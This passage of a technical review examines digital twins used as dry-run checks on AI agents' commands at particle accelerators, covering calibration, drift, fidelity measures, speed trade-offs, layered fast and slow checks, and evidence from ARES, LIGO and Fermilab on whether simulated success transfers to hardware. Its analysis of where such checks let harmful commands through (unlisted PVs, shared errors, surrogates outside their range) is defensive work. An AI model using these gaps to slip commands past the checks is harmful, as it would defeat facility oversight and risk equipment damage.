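Copying every PV correctly would not reveal a magnet that is out of place. Suppose the quadrupole in the earlier example sits 1 mm lower than the twin assumes. The beam then passes 1 mm above the magnet's centre, and the magnet deflects it upwards as well as spreading it. At a distance d beyond the magnet, the beam's centre has moved by

shift = (d/f) × 1 mm.

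At the original strength, the shift after 4 m is 0.8 mm. Doubling the strength increases it to 1.6 mm, so the beam is wider and closer to the upper wall.

| Magnet strength | Vertical beam size | Loss predicted by the twin | Loss on the real machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per m² | 0.92 mm | Practically none | About 3 in a million |
| 4 per m² | 1.32 mm | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 200 |

With a loss limit of 1 in 1,000, the twin accepts a command that causes five times the permitted loss on the machine, even though the twin's arithmetic is correct and its settings match the machine's exactly. Comparing the twin's losses with the machine's before the change would not have exposed the problem, because both are far too small to matter at the original strength.

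How much an unknown matters depends on the quantity being tested. If the magnet were in the right place but 3% stronger than in the twin, the loss at the doubled setting would be about 1 in 5,300, and the command would still be safe.

A facility can allow for such unknowns with a safety margin. If surveyors could guarantee the magnet's height only to within 1 mm, the dry run could test the command with the magnet at both extremes and reject it if either result exceeded the limit. This would cause more false alarms, since most magnets will be closer to their intended positions than these extremes.

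### Fitting the quantities that nobody can read

Measurements of the beam can narrow down some of the unknowns. Before calibration, the Booster's twin was wrong by several percent. Kelly and colleagues suspected mainly its 48 quadrupoles, whose strengths the twin calculated from the current with a formula fitted to measurements from 1992 and 1993. They gave each quadrupole a correction factor,

corrected strength = factor × calculated strength,

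and looked for the 48 factors that best explained how the real beam behaved.

A script set one steering magnet at a time to +22, 0 and −22 amperes and recorded the beam's position around the ring. Kelly and colleagues used the differences between these positions because surveyors often don't know the exact location of each beam position monitor in a large accelerator, and a constant error cancels in a difference. If a monitor reads 0.4 mm too high before and after a change, the measured movement is still right. The twin's predicted movements were mostly within 1 mm of the measured ones, but the discrepancies were much larger than the measurement errors.

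The fitting method, Bayesian inference, starts here from the assumption that each factor is probably close to 1, then gives more weight to combinations of factors that reproduce the measurements. This gives a range of plausible values for each magnet instead of a single number. Kelly and colleagues report that the corrections improved the twin significantly. A dry run could also use the ranges to test a command on several plausible versions of the machine and accept it only if it is safe in all of them.

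The fit has two limitations that matter for testing commands. Kelly and colleagues restricted the factors to between 0.94 and 1.06, because many simulations with a wider range produced unstable beams and the surrogate model used for the fit became less accurate. If one magnet were 10% too strong, the fit could not give it the correct factor and might wrongly adjust the factors of neighbouring magnets instead. The factors can also absorb errors with other causes, such as stray fields. The twin may then match the measured conditions for the wrong reasons and be inaccurate at settings far from them.

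This fit would not find the misplaced quadrupole in the example either, because a calibration can only correct errors that its measurements are sensitive to. A quadrupole that is 1 mm too low deflects the beam by the same amount whatever the steering magnets do, so its effect cancels in the differences along with the monitors' errors. To detect it, staff would have to vary the quadrupole's own strength. A 50% increase would move the beam by 0.4 mm, whereas the beam would not move if the magnet were perfectly centred.

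At ISAC, Hassan and colleagues use the twin to set the focusing but adjust the steering on the live machine, where an optimisation program measures how much beam arrives. They chose not to predict the steering because they don't know exactly where the beam starts, as that part of the machine has too few instruments. The floor has also settled under the equipment, and stray electric and magnetic fields affect the beam differently at each energy. A dry run on such a twin could test an agent's focusing commands, but it would give little evidence that a steering command would work on the live machine.

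### Detecting drift and refitting

Even a well-fitted twin becomes less accurate as the machine changes. Rajput and colleagues distinguish changes in measured quantities, such as a new magnet setting, from drift with unmeasured causes. Particle sources wear out, components heat up and maintenance crews replace equipment. At SPEAR3, a storage ring at SLAC, operators often had to readjust the beam's orbit. Investigators looking for the cause found the closest match in readings of the surrounding air temperature, which suggested that the injector and the ring were expanding and contracting.

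The most direct way to detect drift is to run the twin alongside the machine with the same settings and compare the results. Miceli and colleagues propose this for Twinac, and Hassan and colleagues do it in the ISAC control room. A discrepancy at ISAC can mean that the model is badly calibrated or that something in the accelerator has changed, and a physicist has to find out which.

Other methods use only the incoming data. A program might compare the last hour's readings with those from a reference period and raise an alert if their distribution has changed. Rajput and colleagues warn that this can trigger unnecessary retraining, because a model may still be accurate for the new data. Monitoring the model's prediction errors avoids this problem but requires a measurement to compare with each prediction.

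A staging environment cannot collect all of these measurements. Rajput and colleagues note that when a program predicts a fault and shuts off the beam, nobody can tell afterwards whether the fault would have occurred. Commands rejected in a dry run raise the same problem because they never reach the machine. A facility can find false passes by comparing accepted commands with their real effects, but false alarms stay hidden unless staff investigate some of the rejections. If the twin drifts towards rejecting too many safe commands, the records of accepted commands may still look perfect.

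How staff correct for drift depends on the kind of model. For a physics-based twin, they can repeat the measurements and refit a limited set of parameters, such as the Booster's 48 factors. Retraining a neural network on new data adjusts a much larger number of internal weights and can make it worse at what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This is harmless if the model only has to represent the machine as it is today, but it is serious at a facility that switches between types of beam, because a twin retrained during one experiment may give wrong answers when an earlier configuration returns.

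Continual learning methods are designed to update a model without such losses. One approach mixes stored examples from earlier conditions into the new training data. Another penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which saves storage but preserves earlier learning less reliably. Rajput and colleagues recommend testing an updated model on both old and new data, then running it in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions on live data without affecting decisions. They recommend replacing the old model only if the updated one does better.

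For a staging environment, the test set should also include commands known to be safe or harmful, because an update that improves predictions on average could still let through a harmful command that was correctly rejected before. Much of this is still only planned. In early 2025, Rajput and colleagues wrote that few machine-learning systems had been put into use at accelerators and even fewer had stayed in use long term, and they named drift as a main reason.

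### Measuring fidelity

A facility needs a measure of fidelity and a threshold to decide whether a twin is good enough. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments*, a 2026 paper on computer networks, sets out a procedure that would also work for a beamline. Engineers first choose the quantities that matter for the intended use and set a tolerance for each. They also decide in advance what counts as a failed run, so that nobody can exclude a result later because it is inconvenient. They then run the same commands at the same time on the twin and the real system and compare the results.

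Execution traces are well suited to comparing a twin with its machine. EnvTrace aligns the traces of two programs on one simulator, and the same technique can align the traces of one program run on both a simulator and the real machine. Muñoz and colleagues, cited by Van der Vleuten and colleagues, measured the similarity of a twin and its physical counterpart, first from recorded traces and later while the system was running.

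How the twin's and the machine's traces are aligned affects which faults show up. Dynamic time warping, a common technique, stretches or compresses one trace in time to best match the other. If a real magnet takes two seconds longer than its twin to reach a new current, the two curves may look almost identical after warping. Comparing values at the same moment would reveal the delay, which matters when a script measures the beam immediately after changing the magnet's current. For this reason, *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) prefers same-moment comparisons for physics-based simulations.

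A twin's average error can hide the errors that matter most. If a twin predicts the beam's position to within 0.1 mm at 95% of settings but is wrong by 2 mm at the other 5%, its average error is only about 0.2 mm. An agent exploring new settings may spend much of its time in that 5%. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) checks the twin against stretches of historical data that start from particular states, so the twin has to be accurate in each kind of situation, not merely on average. This method needs enough past data from each situation, and a facility has little or none for settings it has never tried.

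Agreement among several checks is weak evidence of fidelity if they all use the same simulation. *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions* (2026) reports that 97.5% of a robot's simulated instrument placements passed a position check, but cautions that this measures deviations within the simulation, not agreement with physical behaviour. If the simulated table is in the wrong place, every later check can pass despite the error. The reference has to come from outside the simulation, like the wrist-camera image that revealed the 12.5 mm error in the vial holder's position. A second AI model that reviewed only the simulated trace could not have detected that error.

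## Trading speed against fidelity

An accelerator simulation can take from a fraction of a millisecond to several minutes, and the slower ones usually include more of the physics. How long a facility should delay an agent's command for testing depends on what the command could damage and on whether a more detailed simulation would change whether it passes.

### Measured run times

Kaiser, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *Cheetah*, which introduces a fast simulation code of that name. They timed several codes on the same 2.05-metre section of ARES, an electron accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Germany. The section has three quadrupoles and two steering magnets. In *U-Net-based surrogate modeling for attosecond X-ray free-electron lasers*, Wei, Yan and colleagues (2026) timed a neural network against the tracking code ELEGANT for an X-ray laser in Shanghai. *HELIX*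 (Pathak, 2026) describes a simulation toolkit for PIP-II, an accelerator under construction at Fermilab. The table also includes two control-logic simulations from earlier sections.

| Simulation | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control logic: mocks of factory equipment | Answer one tool call | One computer | 1.4–7.3 ms |
| Control logic: 11-BM simulator | Map scan with 12 one-second exposures | Docker containers | About 89 s, paced by the simulated devices |
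| Surrogate: HELIX network | Effect of one cavity on the beam | Apple M3 Max | 0.03 ms |
| Surrogate: network for the Shanghai laser | Image of the electron bunch at the end of the accelerator | One core of an Intel i7-10700 | 150 ms |
| Fast code: Cheetah, beam statistics only | ARES section | Apple M1 Pro laptop | 0.02–0.76 ms |
| Fast code: Cheetah, 100,000 particles | ARES section | Apple M1 Pro laptop | 0.79–1.60 ms |
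| Tracking: Ocelot, without repulsion between particles | ARES section, 100,000 particles | Apple M1 Pro laptop | 182 ms |
| Tracking: Ocelot, with repulsion | ARES section, 100,000 particles | Apple M1 Pro laptop | 22.1 s |
| Tracking: ASTRA, with repulsion | ARES section, 100,000 particles | Apple M1 Pro laptop | 264 s, or 39 s on eight cores |
| Tracking: HELIX, with repulsion | 19 m of PIP-II, 10,000 particles | Apple M3 Max | 97.2 s |
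| Tracking: ELEGANT | Accelerator of the Shanghai laser, 100,000 particles | One core of an Intel i7-10700 | 353 s |

Only the ARES rows share a task, so the others give a rough sense of scale rather than a ranking. The two Ocelot rows show that including the repulsion between particles makes the same code about 120 times slower.

For checking a single command, the fastest codes have little advantage over other fast ones. One step on the real ARES machine takes 10 to 20 seconds, because the magnets have to reach their new settings and a camera has to photograph the beam, so the difference between a 0.02-millisecond check and a 182-millisecond check is negligible. The difference matters when a program tries thousands of settings. Kaiser and colleagues estimate that training a tuning program on 6 million simulated steps would take over 12 days with Ocelot and just over an hour with Cheetah.

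More powerful hardware and compiled code do not always shorten run times. The single-process version of ASTRA took 264 seconds on the laptop but an hour on a cluster node with 192 cores. Pathak replaced part of HELIX with compiled code, but a full comparison run got no faster (147 seconds, compared with 139 before) because that part had accounted for little of the time.

### How Cheetah saves time

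Cheetah can work like an envelope code, without following individual particles. It also combines the transfer matrices of neighbouring components. For three magnets in a row, the combined matrix is

R = R₃ × R₂ × R₁,

and one calculation with R carries the beam through all three. If an agent wants to change only the third magnet, Cheetah can keep the product R₂ × R₁ from the previous run. The shortest times in the table rely on this option, with the user specifying in advance which settings may change.

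To run faster, Cheetah omits repulsion between particles and several other effects by default. The version that doesn't track individual particles also assumes a bell-shaped beam, so it cannot represent a halo. Kaiser and colleagues accepted this loss of accuracy because they wanted a code for training machine-learning systems.

Cheetah is also differentiable, so it can calculate how much each result would change with each setting. A search program can use these rates of change to adjust all the magnets at once. In one simulation, the program used five magnets to centre and focus the beam in about 90 steps, ending within 7 micrometres of every target. If a magnet setting fails a dry run, the rates of change could help the agent find a nearby setting that passes.

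HELIX can calculate exact slopes with the repulsion included, but for up to ten magnets it was faster to change each magnet slightly and rerun the simulation. With 16 magnets, the exact method was 1.45 times faster.

### Fitting a surrogate model

To fit the surrogate for the Shanghai laser, Wei and colleagues ran ELEGANT 10,200 times with different combinations of phases for three accelerating sections. The phases set the timing of the electrons relative to the microwaves that accelerate them. They then trained a neural network to closely reproduce the results of 8,000 of these runs, using another 2,000 to monitor the training and the last 200 to test the finished network.

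Unlike a tracking code, the network performs a fixed series of multiplications and additions on its three inputs, however long the accelerator is. It outputs an image showing the electrons' energies and their positions along the bunch. On the test runs, the peak current derived from this image was wrong by 0.95% on average, while the image itself was wrong by 13.8%. The surrogate could therefore be accurate enough for checking a limit on peak current but not for a test that depends on fine structure in the bunch.

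Building the surrogate first requires 10,200 slow runs. At 353 seconds each, these take about 1,000 hours on one core, so the surrogate saves computing time overall only after roughly 10,200 predictions. It may still be worthwhile for dry runs, because the facility can do the slow runs before beamtime. It is less so if the machine changes often and the surrogate needs frequent refitting. Miceli and colleagues therefore propose comparing surrogates by training time as well as by accuracy and prediction time.

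A surrogate for one component may barely speed up the whole simulation. HELIX takes 336 milliseconds to calculate how one PIP-II cavity affects the beam, and its neural network takes 0.03 milliseconds, about 11,000 times less. Yet a simulation of the beamline with this one surrogate took 1.11 seconds instead of 1.35, because all the other components still needed the original calculation. Training the network took 264 seconds, and Pathak estimates that it would take about 1,100 simulations to save that much time.

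### Outside the training range

Training constrains a surrogate only within the range its examples cover. Wei and colleagues call their network for the Shanghai laser a "local surrogate" because the three phases in its training examples varied by only 0.4 to 0.8 degrees in total.

A simpler formula shows what can go wrong. The energy that an accelerating section gives an electron is proportional to the cosine of the phase. A straight line fitted to this curve between −33.64 and −33.24 degrees, the range of one of the phases, is accurate to better than 1 part in 100,000 within that range. At −10 degrees, the true energy gain is 98% of the maximum, but the line predicts 106%, which is impossible. A neural network can follow more complicated curves than a line, but if its training examples come only from this range, it has no data about −10 degrees either. An agent looking for better settings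 is quite likely to leave the range, and the surrogate will still return a plausible-looking number.

To guard against this, HELIX stores the range of every input in the training data and normally returns to the slow calculation if a value falls outside its range. If it cannot, it stops with an error. However, it checks each input separately. If two magnets always rose together in the training data, a command that raises one and lowers the other could stay within both ranges and still be unlike any training example.

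A check on a surrogate's inputs cannot detect a change to a setting that is not one of them. The Shanghai network has only three inputs, none of them a magnet setting, so if an agent changed a magnet, the predicted bunch would not change. A staging environment therefore has to compare the PVs that the code changes with the surrogate's list of inputs, and use another model if any of those PVs is not on the list.

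Errors can also build up if a surrogate uses its own predictions as inputs for the next step. *Particle tracking with physics-informed deep learning methods* (2026) found that, in tests on a simplified accelerator model, one network's errors grew exponentially with each pass. The network had always received the correct previous state during training. A surrogate that is accurate for one command may therefore be unreliable for a sequence of 20.

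### The cost of a slow check

In an hour, one computer could run the 97-second HELIX simulation 37 times, or the Shanghai surrogate 24,000 times. Simulation speed limits how many alternatives an agent can compare and how many plausible versions of the machine a facility can test a command on. Roussel and colleagues consider testing proposed changes particularly valuable during machine development, when operators want to try many changes in quick succession.

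The machine may also change during the check. Suppose that somebody alters a relevant setting once every 30 minutes on average, at random times. The chance that this happens during a ten-minute check is

1 − e^(−10/30) ≈ 28%,

compared with 0.06% for a one-second check. Even the few seconds that CLARA's twin needs per update are typically longer than the interval between the machine's pulses, as Brynes and colleagues note. They suggest using surrogates, a computing cluster or smaller data transfers to speed up the twin.

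Long waits also tempt people to skip the check. A scientist with one day of beamtime is reluctant to wait ten minutes to test a one-minute measurement. If a check detects 80% of harmful actions but staff bypass it half the time, it stops only 40% of them. A quicker check that detects 50% and always runs would stop more.

Storing results can avoid some of the waiting without any loss of fidelity. HELIX can store the transfer matrices of unchanged components, which cut one calculation for the whole of PIP-II from 339 seconds to 2.67, with identical results. Van der Vleuten and colleagues store the PV changes that each piece of code causes, so EnvTrace doesn't have to run the same code twice. This suits a benchmark, but in live use a stored result can be reused only if the starting state matches as well as the code.

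### The cost of an inaccurate check

In the previous section's quadrupole example, the twin predicted a beam size of 1.32 mm and a loss of about 1 electron in 7,000 at double strength. If the real beam were 5% wider than predicted, the loss would double but stay within the limit of 1 in 1,000. The loss reaches that limit at a beam size of 1.52 mm, so the real beam would have to be about 15% wider than predicted to cause a false pass.

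A 5% error matters much more when the predicted size is 1.48 mm, because the real size could be on either side of the limit. The facility could allow for the error by rejecting every command with a predicted size above 1.44 mm. This safety margin would prevent false passes caused by the error, but the facility would also reject safe commands with real sizes between 1.44 and 1.52 mm. Only a more accurate model can reduce both kinds of mistake.

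How much caution makes sense depends on what each mistake costs. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H the cost of letting a harmful action through and D the cost of rejecting a good one, rejection is the cheaper choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Suppose a wrong rejection wastes ten minutes. If an action could stop the machine for two days, the facility should reject it when the chance of that happening is more than about 0.35%. If the worst outcome is having to repeat a ten-minute scan, the threshold is 50%. Using one threshold for every action would be far too strict for scans or far too lenient for magnet changes.

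### Combining a fast and a slow check

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A one-second check catches 35 of the harmful actions and rejects no harmless ones. A ten-minute check would catch 12 of the remaining 15.

Using the fast check as a filter and running the slow one only on actions that pass saves little time. Of 1,000 actions, 965 pass, and at ten minutes each the slow check takes about 161 hours, compared with 167 for all 1,000. This is because most actions are harmless, and a good filter lets harmless actions through.

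Running the slow check only on actions that could do the kind of harm it detects saves much more time. If only 100 of the 965 actions can affect the beam, and these include all 15 harmful ones, checking those 100 takes about 17 hours.

| Strategy | Slow checks | Total time | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 0 | 17 minutes | 15 |
| Both checks on every action | 1,000 | 167 hours | 3 |
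| Slow check on everything that passes the fast one | 965 | 161 hours | 3 |
| Slow check only on actions that can affect the beam | 100 | 17 hours | 3 |

The slow check stops 12 harmful actions in each of the last three rows. Running 965 slow checks takes about 13 hours for each harmful action stopped, while running 100 takes under an hour and a half. If the equipment stands idle during the checks, running all 965 is worthwhile only when a harmful action causes more than 13 hours of lost equipment time on average.

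Routing also reduces false alarms. If the slow check wrongly rejected 5% of harmless actions, it would reject about 48 of the 950 in the longer version, four times the number of harmful actions it stopped. With routing, it would receive only 85 harmless actions and reject about four.

Running the checks on ten computers instead of one could cut the total time from 161 hours to about 16, but each action would still take ten minutes to check. If an agent needs the result of one action before it can choose the next, nine of the computers would sit idle.

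### When the example's assumptions fail

Three harmful actions pass because the slow check catches 80% of the 15 that the fast check missed. If the facility tested the slow check separately, it would measure how many of all 50 harmful actions that check catches. Suppose this is also 80%, or 40 actions. If those 40 include all 15 that the fast check missed, no harmful actions get through, but if they include all 35 that the fast check caught, the slow check stops only five of the remaining 15 and ten get through. The facility therefore needs to measure the slow check on actions that have already passed the fast one.

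Overlap of this kind is likely when both checks depend on the same information. If the archive contains an outdated motor position, both checks may start from it. A wrong entry in the shared description behind CLARA's twin would affect checks of both the commands and the beam.

The example also assumes a perfect list of actions that can affect the beam. If the list omitted 5 of the 15 harmful ones, the slow check would be applied to only 10 and catch about 8, so about 7 would pass instead of 3. The total time would hardly change, and the slow check's results wouldn't show the problem.

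Names are a poor basis for such a list because even a "measurement" can divert the beam. One common way to image an electron bunch uses a cavity to deflect the beam onto a screen. Wei and colleagues note that facilities cannot do this continuously while users are taking data. It is safer to base the list on the PVs that changed in the fast dry run, including those changed inside functions written by other people, and to send any unfamiliar PV to the slow check.

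The facility can also run the slow check on a random sample of the other actions. Checking 5% of the remaining 865 would take about seven hours. If five of the 865 were harmful, the sample would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any of them, so a clean sample from one batch is weak evidence that the rest are safe. Over many batches, sampling would reveal any serious gaps in the list.

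The fast model's predictions can also help decide which actions need a slower calculation. With a size limit of 1.52 mm and an error of up to 5%, only predictions between about 1.44 and 1.60 mm need one. Some surrogates estimate their own uncertainty, so this band could be set separately for each prediction. The method works only within the surrogate's training range, so anything outside that range should get the slower calculation regardless of the prediction.

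### Choosing a check for each action

Reading a process variable changes nothing on the machine, so testing the read requires only a check that the variable's name exists, not a physics simulation. A "read" that also inserts a screen, starts a detector or deflects the beam should be tested like the actions below.

For an ordinary sample move, the best choice is usually a simulation of the control logic that starts from the motor's current position. The likely mistakes are a wrong sign, a relative move instead of an absolute one, or a value beyond the limits, and a model of the electron beam would detect none of them. If the sample or its holder could hit something, the check also needs a model of the geometry.

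Testing a magnet change requires calculating its effect on the beam. For a small change in a well-measured section, a fast code such as Cheetah or a surrogate model used within its training range should be adequate. Changes near the particle source, or where beam loss is the main concern, justify a slow simulation. HELIX blocks checks of particle-loss limits with its faster envelope model, because that model doesn't track individual particles.

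A new procedure is worth testing in both simulations. The control-logic simulation can test the whole sequence, and the slow simulation can then check each distinct set of magnet values it produces, including the intermediate ones. The slow simulation takes ten minutes per state, but staff can run it the night before without using beamtime. If the agent later repeats the procedure with slightly different numbers, the fast check may be enough if the new values stay within the range already tested.

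### When extra fidelity makes no difference

Adding detail to a simulation is useful only if it could change the decision. In the quadrupole example, any model that predicts the 1.32 mm beam to within 15% leads to the same decision. Extra detail also does not help catch a mistake in the request. If an agent measures copper instead of iron, even a perfect simulation of the beamline will produce good copper data without showing that the agent should have measured iron.

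Extra detail does not always make a simulation more accurate. HELIX calculates the repulsion on a three-dimensional grid around the beam. When the grid extended only three times the beam's typical size from the centre, the predicted beam sizes were wrong by 10–31%, and adding grid points did not fix this. With a grid twice as wide, using 27 times as many points changed the predicted sizes by at most 1.5%.

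The largest uncertainty may come from the condition of the real machine rather than from the simulation code. HELIX predicted that 97.14% of the particles would get through 186 metres of PIP-II, and TraceWin, an established code, predicted 97.29%. Pathak also simulated 25 versions of the first 19 metres with small random errors, such as quadrupoles typically 0.1 mm out of place. Between 75% and 97% of the particles got through without steering corrections, and between 93% and 98% with them. Even the corrected range is much wider than the difference between the two codes. If a facility does not know exactly where its magnets are, 25 quick runs with different positions are more informative than one very detailed run with the design positions.

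In other cases, the simulator's information for a particular question is missing or out of date. Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, a survey of 22 studies, point out that new observations of the physical system can then fill the gap. For a magnet, this could mean a small test step on the real machine, well within its limits. At ARES, such a step takes 10 to 20 seconds, less time than the slower simulations in the table need to predict it.

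## Evidence that simulated success carries over to hardware

Passing a dry run is useful only if commands that work in the simulation usually work on the hardware. In the robotic laboratories described earlier, planned transport movements often worked on the hardware as they had in simulation, but a dilution series did not.

There is still little direct evidence that language-model agents' success in simulation carries over to hardware at large facilities. Researchers have published more detailed measurements for learned controllers, neural networks trained in simulation for one control task and then connected to a real machine.

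### Language-model agents on real instruments

Zhantao Chen and colleagues tested an agent first on a simulated instrument and then at a synchrotron (*An Agentic Artificially Intelligent X-ray Scientist*, a 2025 preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*). The agent prepares X-ray experiments on single crystals, using an existing language model that calls tools through the Model Context Protocol. The team guided and tested it on a virtual six-circle diffractometer, which can turn the crystal and the detector about six axes.

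When a crystal first goes onto a diffractometer, nobody knows exactly which way its planes of atoms face. The agent has to find a few bright spots of scattered X-rays, called reflections, and work out which planes produced them. From these it calculates an orientation matrix U:

direction in the laboratory = U × direction in the crystal.

Software can use this matrix to calculate the motor angles for any other reflection. The angle between two reflections can be used to check their labels. In a cubic crystal, (1,0,0) and (1,1,0) are 45 degrees apart. If the measured angle is 54.7 degrees, the second reflection is more likely to be (1,1,1).

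At a beamline of SLAC's synchrotron, the agent correctly identified the reference reflections and determined the matrix. According to Northeastern University's *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (2026), a motor on the device that orients the sample caused an unexpected problem during the test. The agent detected the problem, changed its approach and used what it had learned in later steps.

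This is the closest published match to the transfer a dry run relies on, but the task suits simulation unusually well. Simple geometry determines where the reflections appear, so a virtual diffractometer can predict their positions accurately. The motor problem is evidence that the agent can adapt, not that the simulator is accurate. A dry run of the same commands would not have revealed it unless somebody had programmed the virtual motor to fail in the same way.

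Other recent results usually cover only simulation or only hardware. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (Reed, Daly and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent working on live hardware commissioned an uncalibrated nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer and reached a frequency precision of about 1 Hz. In a separate project, an agent found a quantum control pulse sequence that performed more than ten times better than published ones, but only in simulation.

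*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) also found that agents could choose process settings in a simulator, and concluded that the settings would need validation in real experiments. *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes agents that prepared and ran an experiment on the Advanced Light Source's accelerator, but notes that most demonstrations of such agents had stayed in simulated or low-stakes settings.

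### Beam tuning at ARES

The best comparison of simulated and real performance comes from ARES, an electron accelerator at DESY. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to steer and focus the beam on a screen by adjusting five magnets. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each result and adjusts its behaviour to increase the reward.

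At each step, the network receives the beam's measured position and size, the magnets' present settings and the beam that the operator wants. It then changes the five settings by limited amounts. The remaining error is the average of four differences from the target:

error = (horizontal position + vertical position + width + height differences) / 4.

The network trained for 6 million steps in Cheetah. Each practice run used a randomly chosen target beam, incoming beam, and set of small misalignments of the quadrupoles and screen. Staff can't easily measure the incoming beam or the misalignments on the real machine, so the network had to learn to work without those measurements.

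Kaiser and colleagues then connected the network to ARES without further training. They ran 22 tests on nine days over an 82-day period. For comparison, they tested Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the measurements during tuning and uses it to choose the next setting. In the table, a run reaches the target if the error falls below 20 micrometres, which is about the accuracy of the screen.

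| Result | Simulation, 300 runs | ARES, 22 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network: median final error | 4 µm | 24 µm |
| Trained network: runs that reached the target | 88% | 41% |
| Trained network: median steps to the target, in runs that reached it | 9 | 15 |
| Bayesian optimisation: median final error | 45 µm | 44 µm |
| Bayesian optimisation: runs that reached the target | 12% | 10% |
| Runs in which the network did better than Bayesian optimisation | 96% | 59% |

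The network was still useful on the real accelerator. It never left the beam worse than at the start, and it usually did better than Bayesian optimisation. However, it reached the target in only 9 of 22 runs, far below the 88% success rate in simulation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval for the real success rate is roughly 21–64%.

Some of the difference comes from the test conditions. The screen's limited accuracy makes errors below 20 micrometres hard to achieve or confirm, and the network had 50 steps on the machine instead of 150. Kaiser and colleagues also suspect the network had adapted slightly too closely to the simulator. Bayesian optimisation performed almost the same in both settings, probably because it learns from whichever machine it is tuning.

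The 22 runs also leave out the networks the team trained earlier. Many of these performed excellently in simulation, but some of them did not work at all on ARES. The published results therefore show that one carefully developed network transferred, but not that a high simulated score usually predicts success.

### Mirror control at LIGO

LIGO detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors about 4 km apart. A control system keeps the mirrors aligned, but it also shakes them slightly, and this noise can hide signals between 10 and 30 Hz. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to control one type of mirror tilt with less noise at LIGO's observatory in Livingston, Louisiana.

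The simulator is based on measurements of the real instrument. Engineers added random signals to the devices that tilt the mirrors, recorded the response and fitted a linear model, in which doubling the signal doubles the predicted response. Each practice run covered 1,024 seconds of simulated time. Between runs, the noise level varied by up to a factor of five, and the frequency of an instability caused by the laser's pressure on the mirrors varied by about 20% up or down. In the real instrument, this frequency shifts as the laser heats the mirrors.

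Before using the network at Livingston, the team tested it in simulation under harsher conditions than those in training. These included up to ten times the normal ground noise, sudden disturbances, and delays of up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They also tried the method on a smaller prototype interferometer at Caltech, where a failure would be less disruptive. If the Livingston instrument loses its alignment with the laser, recovery can take 30 to 90 minutes.

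The network then ran at Livingston without further training. In a December 2024 test, it reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz from 0.79 to 0.025 units, a factor of about 32. In parts of that band, the reduction reached a factor of 100. The published record of this test covers 750 seconds. An earlier network ran for 55 minutes in August 2024 and reduced the noise by a factor of about four.

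In exchange, the mirrors drifted more at low frequencies. The typical tilt error rose from 11.3 to 33 units. At 2.5 nanoradians per unit, the higher figure is about 83 nanoradians, still well within the design limit of 250.

The simulation matched the instrument closely at frequencies above 0.1 Hz but less closely below that, because the model left out the upper stages of the mirrors' suspension, which make the slowest corrections. The network's noise also varied more over time than the standard controller's. Buchli and colleagues expect that this variation could affect searches for gravitational waves if the detector becomes more sensitive.

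One simulated score is not enough to show that a controller is ready for hardware. The team used a conventional optimisation method to design controllers with predicted noise similar to the neural network's, but judged them unfit for the real observatory. In a simulated disturbance, one of them reacted very aggressively, while the neural network responded gently.

The training method had a predecessor in fusion research. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a controller for the magnets that confine and shape the hot plasma in the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne. The trained controller then ran on the real device.

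### Training on recorded data at Fermilab

Some machines lack a physics simulation that is fast or accurate enough for training. Fermilab's Booster, a proton accelerator unrelated to the Brookhaven ring of the same name, needs precisely regulated current in its main magnets. The current rises and falls 15 times a second. Researchers wanted a learned controller for this task, but *Developing Robust Digital Twins and Reinforcement Learning for Accelerator Control Systems* (2021) explains that training on the live machine would involve substantial risk. They instead trained the controller on a digital twin, a neural network fitted to recorded data from the power supply and its controls.

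According to *Uncertainty Aware ML-based surrogate models for particle accelerators* (2022), the existing regulator was operating when the team recorded the data. This limits what the twin can learn. If the regulator always lowers its output when the current is too high, the recordings contain no examples of raising it in that situation. A new controller may raise it while learning, and the twin then has no examples on which to base its prediction.

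The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) reports that the Fermilab controller underwent bench tests but did not run in the Booster's operational control loop. The controller's success on the twin is therefore not yet evidence that it works on the accelerator.

A newer Fermilab project concerns proton injection into the Booster. In *Optimization of the Fermilab Booster Using a Hybrid Bayesian and RL Framework*, Kuklev, Eldred and colleagues write that physics simulations have struggled to reproduce the measured beam losses, especially their locations. They instead collected about 2,000 measurements while varying the injection settings within safe limits, and fitted a surrogate model to the data.

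They then trained reinforcement-learning agents on the surrogate. At each step, an agent could change a setting by at most 5% of its range. The most promising agents restored full efficiency from many random starting points, even after changes in the beam's energy or path. Agents performed better with access to beam position readings and recent history. These results all come from the surrogate, and tests on the real Booster were still in progress in May 2026.

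### Narrow controllers and general agents

The successes at ARES and LIGO are weaker evidence for agents that write their own code. The ARES network can change only five magnets. The LIGO network produces one number 256 times a second, and its design limits that number to between −2,700 and 2,700. Both tasks are narrow enough for developers to simulate most of the conditions that matter. A language-model agent may have access to thousands of PVs and can use them in sequences that nobody has tested.

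These controllers also correct their own mistakes as they go. Suppose a real magnet moves the beam only 80% as far as the simulator predicts. A controller that measures the beam after every step removes 80% of the remaining error each time, so after three steps only

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

of the original error is left. A script that sends one calculated command and moves on leaves 20%. The same simulator could therefore be accurate enough to train the controller but too inaccurate to test the script.

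General agents have an advantage when something unexpected happens, as the X-ray agent's response to the motor problem suggests. But their flexibility makes their behaviour harder to cover with a fixed set of tests.

### Missing physics, noise, delays and faults

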